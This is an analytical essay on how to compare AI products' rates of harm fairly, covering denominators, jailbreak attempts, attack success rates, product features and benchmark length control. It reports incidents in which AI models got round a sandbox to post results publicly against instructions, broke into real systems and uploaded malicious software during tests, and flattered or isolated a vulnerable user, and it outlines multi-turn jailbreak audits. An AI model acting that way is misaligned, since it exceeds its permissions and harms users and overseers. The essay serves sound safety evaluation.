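OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging system, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to post them to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. A sandbox, or restricted computing environment, should have prevented this, but the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted the results. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

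A tester who stopped every run after 30 minutes would have missed the breach, and the new model would have looked no more dangerous than its predecessors. OpenAI points out that persistence gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. Because the model's own persistence creates those opportunities, a comparison of models should count them.

OpenAI paused access to the model after this and similar incidents. It also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and that training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This training and new monitoring allowed the company to restore limited access. The developer could reduce the danger late in a run, as with long conversations.

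Some studies of agents are right to adjust for length because they address a different question. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) used the design of medical cohort studies to follow 200 agents, built on nine models, through the same 18 data-analysis tasks. It recorded "curiosity", which meant opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't require, and "probing", which meant going beyond the assignment, for example by searching other folders or trying something the system had blocked. Curiosity occurred in 23% of the tasks and probing in 18%.

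An agent that had already been curious during a task had 1.96 times the odds of going on to probe (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 3.55). This figure is adjusted for the model, the task and the number of commands the agent had issued so far.

Jiang and Colditz wanted to know whether curiosity leads to probing. An agent on its fortieth command has had more time to be curious than one on its fourth, and it may also be more or less likely to probe at that stage for other reasons. How far the agent has got is therefore a confounder, and adjusting for it makes sense. (Opening an extra file uses up a command, so curiosity also affects the command number a little.)

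Adjusting for the number of commands would be wrong for someone choosing between models. Suppose model X issues 20 commands per task and model Y issues 60, and at each command an agent that hasn't yet probed has a 1% chance of doing so. A customer with 100 tasks should expect probing in about 18 of them with X and 45 with Y. The adjustment would make the models look identical, because their risk per command is the same.

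However, more work doesn't always bring more risk. In the cohort, curiosity appeared in 32% of the first six tasks and 19% of the later twelve, while probing appeared in 17% to 19% of tasks throughout.

Jiang and Colditz measured how long an agent had worked by counting tasks instead of hours because models work at different speeds. A model that completes ten tasks in an hour has more chances to misbehave than one that completes two. If both probe in 18% of tasks, the faster one will have five times as many incidents per hour only because it completes five times as many tasks.

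### What to divide by

The choice of denominator, such as tasks or hours, can adjust a comparison for conversation length even if nobody intended an adjustment. Many analysts who would hesitate to include conversation length in a regression readily report harms per message, which also adjusts for it.

In the example of assistants A and B, suppose each user has one conversation, with 5 messages if it is short and 50 if it is long. A's 90,000 short conversations and 10,000 long ones contain 950,000 messages in total. B's 50,000 short conversations and 50,000 long ones contain 2,750,000.

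| | Assistant A | Assistant B | B divided by A |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Users | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.0 |
| Messages | 950,000 | 2,750,000 | 2.9 |
| Harms | 29 | 105 | 3.6 |
| Harms per 10,000 users | 2.9 | 10.5 | 3.6 |
| Harms per million messages | 30.5 | 38.2 | 1.25 |

B looks 3.6 times as harmful per user but only 25% more harmful per message. The reason is that

harms per message = harms per user ÷ messages per user.

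B has 3.6 times as many harms per user and 2.9 times as many messages per user, so it has 1.25 times as many harms per message. If B caused the extra messages, as it did in the random-assignment version of the example, dividing by messages removes most of the harm B caused from the comparison.

Longer conversations distort the comparison further. If long conversations run to 100 messages, with the same people and the same 29 harms from A and 105 from B, both assistants have 20 harms per million messages and look equally safe. At 200 messages, A has 11.8 and B has 10.2, so B looks 13% safer although it still harms 76 more people. A developer could improve its safety record per message by persuading users to send more messages.

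When comparing rates of harm, the denominator should be something the product can't change. Road-safety statistics often divide deaths by distance travelled, which works reasonably well because a car doesn't cause its driver to take a longer trip. Conversation length is a poor denominator for chatbots because a chatbot can persuade its user to keep talking. The best choice is usually the number of people who started using the chatbot, all followed for the same period.

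A rate based on weekly active users can hide a difference in how many people are harmed. Suppose 1,000 people join each of two products, A and B, and over the next four weeks 5 come to harm on A and 20 on B. A's members use it in one of those weeks on average, and B's in all four. If each week that a person uses a product counts as one user-week, both products have 5 harms per 1,000 user-weeks, because B has four times as many harms and four times as many user-weeks. A rate per conversation can also mislead, because an app that started a new chat every 20 messages would have more conversations and so a lower rate, with no change in harm.

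Rates per message are useful for other purposes. A company needs them to decide how many reviewers to hire, and an engineer might use them to check whether a new model version gives fewer bad replies. For agents, a rate per task suits a customer who decides in advance what work to hand over. It is less suitable if the agent can create further tasks for itself, because the model again influences the denominator.

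### Users who arrive wanting to talk

A developer with many long conversations could reasonably object that some people want long conversations before they open the app, perhaps because they live alone, can't sleep or are writing a novel. If these people tend to choose one assistant, its conversations will be longer even if it did nothing to prolong them. Anyone who ignores this when comparing developers will blame that assistant's developer for its case mix.

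The evidence offers some support for the objection. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, average usage differed by less than 2 minutes a day between the versions of ChatGPT, but individuals ranged from about 1 minute to nearly 28. Usage therefore varied mostly because people differed. All the versions ran on the same underlying model, so the gap between two companies' products could be larger.

The chat logs that Moore and colleagues collected are harder to interpret. Of the 14 people who submitted more than one conversation, 4 had their longest one within the first 6% of their recorded history. Those 4 may have arrived wanting to talk at length, or the chatbot may have got them to keep talking almost from the start.

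The right response to the objection is to adjust for the need people arrived with, rather than the length of the conversations they went on to have. Suppose 10% of A's users and 30% of B's arrive wanting long conversations and would have them with either assistant. A draws none of its other users into long conversations, while B draws in two out of every seven. Long conversations then involve 10% of A's users and 50% of B's, and the expected harms are 29 and 105, as in the original table.

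We can instead stratify users by whether they wanted a long conversation when they arrived. Among those who did, the risk is 20 in 10,000 on both assistants. Among the others, it is 1 in 10,000 on A and 6.4 in 10,000 on B. If both assistants had the same mix of users as the two combined, with 20% wanting long conversations, A would have 4.8 harms per 10,000 users and B would have 9.1, so B is 1.9 times as harmful. As in the mixed example at the end of the first section, the right figure lies between the raw ratio of 3.6 and the length-adjusted ratio of 1.0.

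To make this adjustment, an analyst needs facts about users that predate their first use of the assistant. The most direct is what they wanted it for, which a company could ask at sign-up. If it didn't ask, the first message is a fair substitute, unless the app suggested it. Someone who opens with "I can't sleep and I need to talk" probably wants a longer conversation than someone who asks how many grams are in an ounce.

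Loneliness, living alone, earlier mental illness, free time and habits with other chatbots could affect both how long someone wants to talk and their risk of harm. Fang and colleagues asked about several such traits at the start of their trial. By the end, people who had used companion chatbots more often were more dependent on ChatGPT and showed more problematic use, and people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others were lonelier. These results come from an exploratory regression that also included daily usage and how much people trusted the chatbot at the end of the trial. They are useful for choosing which questions to ask at sign-up, but not for estimating how much each trait matters.

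For people who switch from another assistant, the usual length of their earlier conversations would be especially informative. It reflects both what they wanted and how the earlier assistant affected them, but the new one can't have influenced it. If the same developer made both assistants, though, the earlier one may have led people to have conversations of that length. Adjusting for earlier length would still be correct for comparing the new products, but it would hide part of the developer's overall record.

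## Jailbreak attempts

A jailbreak attempt is a user's effort to get a model to produce what its rules forbid. As with hours-long conversations, the number of attempts depends on both what users arrive wanting and what the developer does. A developer whose product sees ten times as many attempts as a rival's may well have more users who want to break the rules. But a refusal may also prompt a user to try again, a ban may stop them, anonymous access may let them back in, and a reputation for weak safeguards may make trying seem worthwhile.

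```
product used  <--  intent before first use  -->  attempts  -->  harm
product used  -->  refusals, bans, access   -->  attempts  -->  harm
```

In the first row, jailbreak attempts are a sign of intent, which is a confounder, so adjusting for them removes some of the distortion it causes. In the second row, attempts are a mediator, so adjusting for them leaves out harm that the developer caused.

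### Splitting a fivefold difference

Suppose two products, P and Q, each have a million conversations, and every successful jailbreak attempt causes one harm. Assume also that people would have the same number of conversations on either product, so that differences in the number of conversations don't affect the comparison.

| | P | Q | P's users, if they had used Q |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 |
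| Share that succeed | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Harms | 100 | 500 | 200 |

Q had 5 times as many harms as P. The last column, which nobody can observe directly, lets us split that ratio into two factors, 2 × 2.5. P's users caused 100 harms on P and would have caused 200 on Q, so the product accounts for the factor of 2. Q's users caused 500 harms on Q, where P's would have caused 200, so the difference in users accounts for the factor of 2.5.

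The same people would do twice as much harm with Q as with P, because they make four times as many attempts on Q and each is half as likely to succeed. The rate per attempt makes Q look twice as safe, since only 5% of attempts succeed on Q, compared with 10% on P.

The number of extra harms attributed to the product, unlike the product's ratio, depends on which users we move. Moving P's users to Q adds 100 harms, so the product accounts for 100 of the 400 extra harms and the user mix for 300. If we move Q's users to P instead, and they make a quarter as many attempts there, they cause 250 harms. The product then accounts for 250 of the extra harms and the mix for 150. The ratio is 2 in both cases, but an analyst who reports counts should state which group of users they refer to.

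Everything depends on the figure of 4,000. If P's users would make *x* attempts on Q, the ratio of harms is

0.05*x* / 100 = *x* / 2,000.

Q is therefore the more harmful product for these people if they would make more than 2,000 attempts on it. Using the rate per attempt means assuming that *x* is 1,000, so that Q has no effect on how often people try. Using the raw ratio means assuming that *x* is 10,000, so that the two groups of users are equally inclined to try. Someone who has only the totals can't tell whether Q is twice as safe as P or five times as harmful. The true figure could fall outside even that range if Q discourages attempts more than P does, or if Q's users are less inclined than P's to make them.

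The success rate per attempt may not be a fair measure even of the safeguards. Suppose that on both products, 1 in 10 skilled attempts succeeds and 1 in 30 casual attempts does. P's users would make 1,000 skilled attempts on either product. They would also make 3,000 casual attempts on Q, but none on P, because P deters casual attempts. On P, 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed. On Q, 100 skilled and 100 casual attempts succeed, out of 4,000 in total. These are the figures in the table. P's success rate is higher only because it deterred the attempts that were most likely to fail, even though any given attempt is equally likely to succeed on either product.

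### How developers change the number of attempts

Retries alone can produce a gap as large as the one between P and Q. Imagine 1,000 people who each want one forbidden thing and stop once they have it. On one assistant, each attempt has a 10% chance of success and everyone gives up after one refusal, so 100 people succeed. On another, each attempt has a 5% chance, but people try up to five times. They make about 4,520 attempts in total, and 226 people succeed, more than twice as many as on the first assistant, even though each attempt is half as likely to work.

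*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026), a paper on emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations, found that when a chatbot repeats the same refusal word for word, the user either escalates or stops. Since escalating adds attempts and stopping reduces them, the finding suggests that refusals affect the number of attempts, but it doesn't show by how much or in which direction overall. The paper recommends that refusals acknowledge the user's point of view and offer a constructive next step. If that works, a developer could reduce the number of attempts without making any single attempt harder.

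A second study, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), tested persistence with scripted users who had suicidal thoughts and declined up to 10 times when a chatbot referred them to help. In 1,852 of 2,550 sequences, or 73%, the chatbot gave a reply with no referral before the script ran out. This suggests that retrying matters because a chatbot's tenth response can differ from its first. However, declining help isn't a jailbreak attempt, and a reply without a referral isn't necessarily harmful. The study also doesn't measure how often real people persist, because the script fixed how long users did.

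Developers could measure that themselves by randomly assigning different wordings of a refusal and counting how many people try again after each.

For bans, anonymous access and reputation, the argument rests on plausible mechanisms and not on measured effects. Bans matter most if a few people make most of the attempts. If 100 people would each make 50 attempts in a month, a rule that bans them after the fifth cuts the total from 5,000 to 500. If half of them can return once under a new account, the total is 750, and if nobody needs an account at all, the ban may do very little. (Bans also remove people from a company's later data, which is a separate problem.)

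A product's reputation can make its existing users more willing to attempt jailbreaks, which is part of the product's effect on them. It can also attract people who already intend to misuse the product. Those people become part of the user mix, so the factor of 2.5 may not be just bad luck for Q's developer.

Suppose the extra intent among Q's users, which accounts for 6,000 attempts and 300 harms, came entirely from people attracted by Q's reputation. If those people would otherwise have used P and made a quarter as many attempts, they would have caused 150 harms there, so the reputation added 150. If they would otherwise have given up, it added all 300. Comparing the same people on both products leaves out this added harm, as it does with advertising to teenagers.

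### When a variable is both proxy and consequence

Epidemiologists have studied the general form of this problem. In *To Adjust or Not to Adjust? When a "Confounder" Is Only Measured After Exposure*, Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021) consider a variable that the exposure affects but that also reflects an unmeasured confounder. They calculate the bias in the estimated total effect with and without adjustment for this variable, assuming that every relationship is linear and no variable changes the effect of another.

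In the terms used here, the exposure is the product, the outcome is harm, the later variable is attempts and the unmeasured confounder is intent. Let *a* be the effect of intent on the choice of product, *b* its effect on attempts and *d* its effect on harm by other routes, and let *c* be the effect of attempts on harm. If each variable's random error has a variance of 1, then

error without adjustment = *a*(*d* + *bc*) / (1 + *a*²).

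The formula does not include the product's effect on attempts, because not adjusting for attempts leaves that path intact. The error with adjustment depends on that effect and on a second kind of hidden variable, such as technical skill, that affects attempts and harm but not the choice of product. Attempts are a collider because both the product and skill affect them, so adjusting for attempts creates a misleading association between the product and skill.

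In the paper's numerical example, *a*, *b* and *d* are 0.3, *c* is 0.7, and the second hidden variable affects both attempts and harm by 0.2. The product affects attempts by 0.4 and has no other effect on harm. The last row below gives the results for that case. The other rows use the same equations with a weaker effect of the product on attempts.

| Product's effect on attempts | True total effect | Estimate without adjustment | Estimate with adjustment |
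|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

Adjusting helps in the first two rows, where attempts mostly reflect who the users are. It hurts in the last row because it removes nearly all of a real effect. With these numbers, the two methods are equally wrong when the product's effect on attempts is about 0.26.

Reporting both estimates won't always give a range that contains the true value. It does in the last two rows, but in the first row both estimates are too high. Attempts are an imperfect sign of intent, so adjusting for them leaves some of the confounding in place.

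Groenwold and colleagues then tested 78,125 combinations of coefficients, keeping the direct effect of the exposure at zero and giving each of the other seven coefficients a value of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Both estimates were generally biased. Adjusting did worse as more of the exposure's effect ran through the later variable. It tended to do better when the unmeasured confounder strongly affected both exposure and outcome, though even then it sometimes produced a large error in the opposite direction. The share of combinations in which one method did better would be a poor guide to AI products, since nobody chose the combinations to resemble them.

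The paper's three applications also support different conclusions. In one, on neuroticism and death, people's ratings of their own health may be both a result of neuroticism and a sign of unmeasured illness. Under the values the researchers thought most realistic, the error was 0.08 without adjustment and −0.03 with it. In another, a hypothetical reader checks a study of blood sugar and blood pressure that adjusted for body mass index measured two months too late. Adjusting was better in 82.7% of 100,000 combinations of plausible values.

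The third uses real data on 132 schoolchildren and is the most informative, because the data also include the confounder measured at the right time. The researchers estimated how much reading skill in the first year of school affects reading skill in the third, with children's ability to handle the sounds of words as the confounder. Adjusting for that ability in year 1 gave an effect of 0.70. Leaving it out gave 0.74, and using the year 2 measurement instead gave 0.63, so adjusting for the late measurement produced a larger error than not adjusting at all. Both errors are small compared with the 95% confidence interval around 0.70, which ran from 0.43 to 0.97.

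The researchers warn that their results are not evidence that adjusting for later variables is a good idea. They advise against presenting only one of the two estimates without acknowledging the uncertainty, and suggest that collecting data on the confounder itself may be better if both errors could be large.

Comparing users' intent to jailbreak two products, P and Q, requires signs of intent that the products can't have influenced. One candidate is the share of new users whose first message is a jailbreak attempt. If it were 2 in 10,000 on P and 5 in 10,000 on Q, that would suggest Q's users are about 2.5 times as inclined to try. Refusals and bans can't have affected a new user's first message, but Q's reputation can, so Q might still have caused some of the difference. Counting people who return under a new account after a ban would also exaggerate how inclined Q's users are to try.

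### Attack success rates in tests

Testers can avoid the problem of intent by sending every model the same attacks and reporting the share that succeed, called the attack success rate. Like other fixed tests, this measures a direct effect. It can show which model is harder to jailbreak with a given amount of effort, but not how hard each model's users will try.

Comparisons of attack success rates are often invalid. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together are enough to make two such rates comparable. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. A two-year survival rate and a three-year survival rate, for example, don't meet this condition. Measurement validity means that the test measures those quantities accurately. To check either condition, a tester has to specify what counts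 as success, which forbidden goals matter and how often each arises, and what resources the attacker has.

Conceptual coherence often breaks down over the number of tries. The name suggests a share of attacks, but testers usually report the share of goals that an attacker reached, and some of them count a goal as reached if any one of many tries succeeds. If each try has a chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

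1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

A published comparison of two attack methods reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the first method counted as successful if any of 392 responses succeeded, while the second had only one response per goal. With a 1% chance per try, 392 tries succeed at least once about 98% of the time, so we can't tell from the gap which method is better.

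The number of tries also affects comparisons between models. If two models each comply with forbidden requests on 20% of single tries, they can still differ widely after ten. One model might always comply with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest, so after ten tries at each request it has still complied with only 20% of them. The other might have a 20% chance of complying on each try at any request, so after ten tries it has complied with 89% of them. A one-try test ranks the two models equal, although the second is far more dangerous when users keep trying.

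The number of tries to compare should reflect how often people actually retry, which the product's refusals influence, so neither one nor ten is correct in general.

Jailbreak tests can be invalid because the requests they treat as harmful are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 requests from an earlier study, in which models had complied with 31% to 52% of the requests without any attack. Some asked only for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests in the political activity category, they judged that compliance would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. A model that sensibly answers harmless requests gets a worse score than one that refuses them.

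The other common failure is in judging the responses, which testers usually leave to a language model or another automatic judge. Let *α* be the true success rate, *t* the share of real successes that the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average the test will report

*tα* + *f*(1 − *α*).

The paper gives an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough for a fair comparison, and running more attacks would only make the false gap look more certain. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to report the judge's errors separately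 for each system.

The study of declined referrals shows how such errors can affect a real comparison. Its measure was how many times a chatbot kept referring the user to help, and the automatic judge treated a blank reply as a reply with no referral. Of the 21 sequences that ended that way, 12 came from Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. With those sequences included, that model persisted through 9.33 refusals on average, compared with 9.94 for the older Gemini 3.7 Flash. After the researchers excluded them, the averages were 9.75 and 10.00. The newer model still did slightly worse, but more than half of the gap had come from blank replies. (A blank reply is no help to a suicidal person either, so whether to exclude it depends on what the test is meant to measure.)

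### Responsibility in *Raine v. OpenAI*

All of this assumes that a developer should answer for harm that follows when a user gets round its rules, which OpenAI has disputed in court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI was negligent and failed to warn of the danger.

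The family's case is largely about what the chatbot itself did. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam first used ChatGPT for homework and other everyday tasks, and later began telling it about his mental health. According to the complaint, the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't, and it also discouraged him from confiding in his parents and gave him information that put him in greater danger. The Decoder reported that the family also accuses OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

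OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company says that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he began using it. According to Gizmodo, the company also says he broke its rules, including those against using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, using it for suicide or self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

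The published counts can't settle the dispute. Fortune reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The family can point out that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as their son did, but some of those mentions may come from the crisis-line referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence. Checking this requires reading the conversations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the complaint quoted them selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025, it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed.

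The case was still at an organisational stage in the summer of 2026. In February, over Matthew Raine's opposition, a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California and paused them until a trial judge was assigned (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). MLex also reported that in August Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases.

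A court has to decide what OpenAI owed one person, which is a separate question from how its product compares with others. OpenAI's point about earlier suicidal thoughts is strong for the comparison, because they are part of case mix. But it doesn't rule out the family's account, because a product can increase the risk to someone already at high risk.

The user's breaking the rules is a weaker reason to leave a harm out of the record. All 600 harms on P and Q involved a user breaking the rules, so excluding such harms would leave both products with a count of zero. The developer also writes the rules. If those rules forbid any use for self-harm, every case in which a chatbot helps someone harm themselves involves a violation, however little the person did to get round the safeguards.

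A better version of the developer's argument is that a sufficiently determined user would have got past any assistant's safeguards. A comparison of total effects already allows for this, because harm that would have happened on either product cancels out. If product P's users cause 100 harms on P and would cause 200 on product Q, only the additional 100 count against Q.

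## Product features and rules about who may use the product

A developer decides whether to give its assistant features such as a memory of past chats, a voice, tools such as a web browser, or permission to work for hours without supervision. It also decides whether to put filters around the model that stop some requests and replies. These features can change a user's risk of harm, so they are mediators. A company whose product has many of them may object that a fair comparison should match people who use the same features, for example people who use memory on each product.

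Suppose two companies build assistants C and D on the same model, and a researcher randomly assigns 100,000 people to each. Memory is off by default on C, and 10% of its users turn it on. Memory is on by default on D, and 80% of its users keep it on. On both assistants, every user's risk of harm over a year is 6 in 10,000 with memory on and 2 in 10,000 with it off.

| | Assistant C | Assistant D |
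|---|---:|---:|
| Users with memory | 10,000 | 80,000 |
| Harms among them | 6 | 48 |
| Users without memory | 90,000 | 20,000 |
| Harms among them | 18 | 4 |
| Harms in all | 24 | 52 |

The raw ratio of 2.2 is the right one for judging the companies, because D's developer chose the default setting that exposed 70,000 more people to the higher risk and so caused 28 more harms. When the comparison adjusts for that setting, C and D are equally safe, because they use the same model.

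A firm building its own app on another company's model has good reason to adjust for product features, because it will choose the features itself. But parents and regulators need to compare whole products, including their features. Adjusting for memory would also give OpenAI no credit for its safety summaries, which use a kind of memory to make later chats safer.

In real usage data, C's memory users, who chose to turn the feature on, may also differ from D's, most of whom left the default setting alone. If only D has a voice mode, C has no voice users to compare with D's. A tester can switch the voice off, but then the result describes a product that many of D's customers don't use. As with conversation length, it is better to adjust for the purpose people came with, such as writing code or companionship, than for the features they use.

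### Three layers of safety

In *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), Steel, Owen and Bridgman of McGill University tested chatbots with and without most of the product around them. They distinguish three layers of safety. The first is the model and its safety training. The second is the developer system, which other companies' software reaches through an interface called an API and which usually adds few safeguards. The third is the consumer system, the public website or app, which can add filters, hidden instructions, memory and age settings.

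In each test, an attacker model talked to a chatbot for up to 20 turns, starting with a harmless topic and working towards one of ten harmful goals. The goals came from six categories of harm in Bill C-34, a Canadian online-safety bill. Another model judged whether the chatbot had fully complied. There were 420 valid runs, 60 for each system below.

| Product | Attacks that succeeded through the API | Attacks that succeeded on the website |
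|---|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | No public API | 5% |

ChatGPT and Gemini are equally easy to attack according to the API figures, but Gemini is much easier to attack on the websites, where the public uses them. Claude resisted nearly every attack even without the consumer layer, so its safety comes mainly from the model.

Meta AI's safety comes mainly from a filter, which ended 87% of the runs, or about 52 of 60. An analyst who wanted to compare models might look only at the conversations that the filter let through. Attacks succeeded in 3 of those 8 or so, which is 38%, the same as the figure for ChatGPT's website. This would be a poor estimate even of the model's own safety, because the filter blocked some kinds of harm more than others. As a verdict on Meta's product it would be absurd, since it leaves out nearly everything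 that kept the product safe. (The filter had a cost, too. It often stopped a conversation at its harmless first message and locked the account for 24 hours, and the audit's success rates don't count harmless requests that a product refuses.)

The drop from 62% to 38% for ChatGPT is harder to explain. The website gave the researchers' free account a smaller model, GPT-5.3-mini, 93% of the time and the flagship GPT-5.5 the rest, while the API tests used GPT-5.3-chat. So Steel and colleagues can't say how much of the drop came from added safeguards and how much from the different models. An engineer would need to know this, but a regulator comparing companies mostly would not, because OpenAI also decides which model its free users get.

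Google replaced Gemini's model during the audit, and the researchers repeated the API tests on the new version. The overall success rate of attacks barely changed, from 58% to 62%. But successful attacks seeking self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, while those seeking cyberbullying messages rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6. Whether the update made Gemini safer depends on how much weight each kind of harm gets.

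The audit also doesn't measure most of the effects of memory, because the researchers started with fresh accounts to isolate the safety layer. They point out that a chatbot that remembers a vulnerable teenager for weeks could deepen the teenager's dependence on it. The success rates they report apply to a determined attacker with almost no history on the product.

### Break-ins during a misconfigured test

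The setting in which a model works can also seem like something to adjust for, especially when someone other than the developer set it up incorrectly. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but an error in the test environment had left them connected. The same outside partner had built all four tests, and the models ran without the security filters that Anthropic puts on its released products.

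In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still treats them mainly as a problem with the supply of tests, not as separate failures of four models. Anthropic, however, changed its mind after a longer investigation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

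Both accounts can be right, because the harm required both an open connection and a model that would use it to attack. Suppose an error leaves 10 of 1,000 test runs connected to the internet, and the model does something harmful in 80% of those, or 8 runs. A model that did so in only 30% would have produced 3 harmful runs, and without the configuration error there would have been none. The error therefore accounts for all 8 harmful runs, and the model's greater tendency to do harm accounts for 5 of the same 8. Attributing every harmful run to the error doesn't rule out the model as a cause too.

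A fair comparison between models requires knowing what another model would have done in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated copy of the most serious case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public code repository and 15 outside systems had installed it. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so the gap in a real environment could be larger or smaller.

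Other evidence counts against excusing Mythos 5. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the original incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions online.

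A comparison of developers should also count the bad setting in Anthropic's record, at least in part, because Anthropic chose the partner and decided to run the tests without its usual filters. But it would be wrong to add the four incidents to a rate of harm per customer, since no customer was involved and customers get a different product from the one tested. Anthropic estimates that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. Counting harm during testing separately would keep the incidents visible without mixing two kinds of exposure.

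### Adjusting quality rankings for length and style

Since 2024, people who rank chatbots by quality have been adjusting for answer length, which is part of the model's own behavior. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark, gives every model the same 805 instructions. A model's win rate is the average probability that a judge, itself a language model, prefers its answer to a baseline model's. The judge favored long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that one model's win rate was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. A developer could therefore raise its model's ranking by making the model wordier.

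Their solution was to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted a logistic regression of the form

log-odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term.

The length term depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, with extra length counting for less as the gap grows. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the predictions over all the instructions gives the length-controlled win rate. If the terms for one instruction add up to 0.4 and the length term is 0.5, removing the length term lowers the model's chance of winning from 60% to about 48%.

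Dubois and colleagues call length a mediator and the result a direct effect, so they knew they were leaving out any effect that works through length. After the adjustment, the model that had ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Claude 3 Opus rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, overtaking a wordier open model that fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. The ranking also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order.

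A few months later LMSYS, the group that ran Chatbot Arena, made a similar change to its own ranking. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes adding four features to the regression that turns votes into scores. These are the differences between the two answers in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists, each divided by the total for both answers. An extra 20 tokens (fragments of words) therefore matters more when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. With all four controlled, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th.

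AlpacaEval's improved correlation is therefore a little hard to interpret, because Dubois and colleagues checked their ranking against votes that also went more often to longer answers. The improvement suggests that the automatic judge favored longer answers more than people did, but it doesn't show that a ranking with no reward for length is correct.

An answer may also be longer because it is better. LMSYS concedes that a model that writes out its reasoning, for example, could give answers that are both better and longer. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that answers won more often when the researchers asked for detail and less often when they asked for brevity, and attributes this to the amount of information in the answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges scored answers against lists of criteria. Among answers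 to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, because they covered more of the criteria. But two families of models, whose answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters, had nearly identical mean scores (0.875 and 0.868). The judges were rewarding completeness rather than length, so adjusting for length within a question would have removed some real differences in quality.

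The method also has technical weaknesses. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that it needs both long and short answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. For a model that always gives long answers, the adjusted win rate is an extrapolation. The adjustment doesn't fully prevent gaming either. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length moved one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29%.

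Both kinds of adjustment are still in use. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses the length control built into another benchmark, Arena-Hard-v2, and Arena's *FAQ* says the voting site, now called Arena, still uses style control. However, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the web search ranking went back to unadjusted scores by default in August 2025 because style seemed to have different effects there.

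The changelog also records corrections to some newer scores for AI agents. Until September 2026, the "steerability" score measured only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that got things right the first time got no credit. Arena now scores every turn it can judge. In October it made a similar change to a score that had covered only sessions in which a command failed. Both old scores had the same fault as a success rate per jailbreak attempt, because the model's behavior affected which cases counted.

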